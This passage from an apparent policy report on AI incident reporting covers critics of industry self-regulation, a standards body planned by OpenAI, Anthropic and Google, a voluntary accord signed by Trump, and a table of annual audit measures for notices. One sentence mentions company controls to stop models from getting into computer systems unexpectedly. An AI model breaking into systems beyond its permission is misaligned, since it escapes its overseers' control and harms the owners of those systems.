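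Critics disagree about where such a body would go wrong. Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) warns that self-regulators can fine firms and shut them out of a market, and that the government tends to take over such bodies. In 1975, Congress greatly expanded the SEC's power over self-regulators in finance. Both criticisms could prove right at different times. The largest companies could write the early rules, and a later administration could use the body to pressure those companies' rivals. Thomas accepts that capture and stifling rules are both dangers, and relies on the independent majority and the supervisor to check them.

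The proposal now closest to launching is a standards body that OpenAI is developing with Anthropic and Google. OpenAI confirmed the work in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that it would set standards for how developers report safety and security incidents. The White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Some people in the industry fear that the new body will become a barrier for smaller companies and developers of open models.

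The voluntary accord that Trump signed with six companies on 29 September is weaker still as a source of notices. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that its text allows that some steps may later become law. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and aim to have board committees review compliance by the end of January, CNA reports. They have also promised controls to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. These steps could help a company discover a breach like the Medicare one sooner, but no published step requires it to tell the victim or a government.

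### What an auditor should count each year

GAO, or another auditor outside the agencies that send and receive notices, should check the system every year and publish the results. The auditor should compare the sender's records with the recipient's, because agencies have wrongly certified their own work before. The levels in the last column are starting points that Congress could adjust after the first year.

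| Measure | How to check it | What should prompt a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Send 100 dummy notices about invented companies through the whole chain | Fewer than 97 arrive |
| Acknowledgement | Sample real notices and look for a named person and a time | More than 5 per cent late or missing |
| Company delay | Compare the date in the company's logs with the date of its notice | Any theft reported after the deadline |
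| Decisions | Count notices with no recorded decision after 10 business days | More than 2 per cent |
| Agreement between records | Compare the index with each agency's own list | More than 1 per cent of names missing from either |
| Corrections | Trace withdrawn flags to every recipient | Removal takes longer than adding a name |
| Legal ground | Read a sample of flags, including those on the government's critics | Any flag without a signed decision or, for a lead, a stated reason |
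| Usefulness | Count notices that led to an investigation, a warning or a refusal | Fewer than 1 per cent for any type of event |

Dummy notices are the cheapest of these tests and the hardest to fake. If each hand-off worked 95 per cent of the time and nobody retried, about 77 of the 100 dummy notices would arrive. About 99 would arrive if the acknowledgements and retries worked as intended. If all 100 arrived, the auditor could be fairly confident that the true failure rate was below 3 per cent. Staff must not know which notices are dummies, or they will take more care with those.

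The right response to a low usefulness score depends on the type of report. If thousands of reports about chip transfers lead to nothing, this suggests that the reporting threshold is too low, and Congress should raise it. Reports of stolen weights may be so few that none leads to an arrest in a given year, but a single early warning could still justify the duty to report them.
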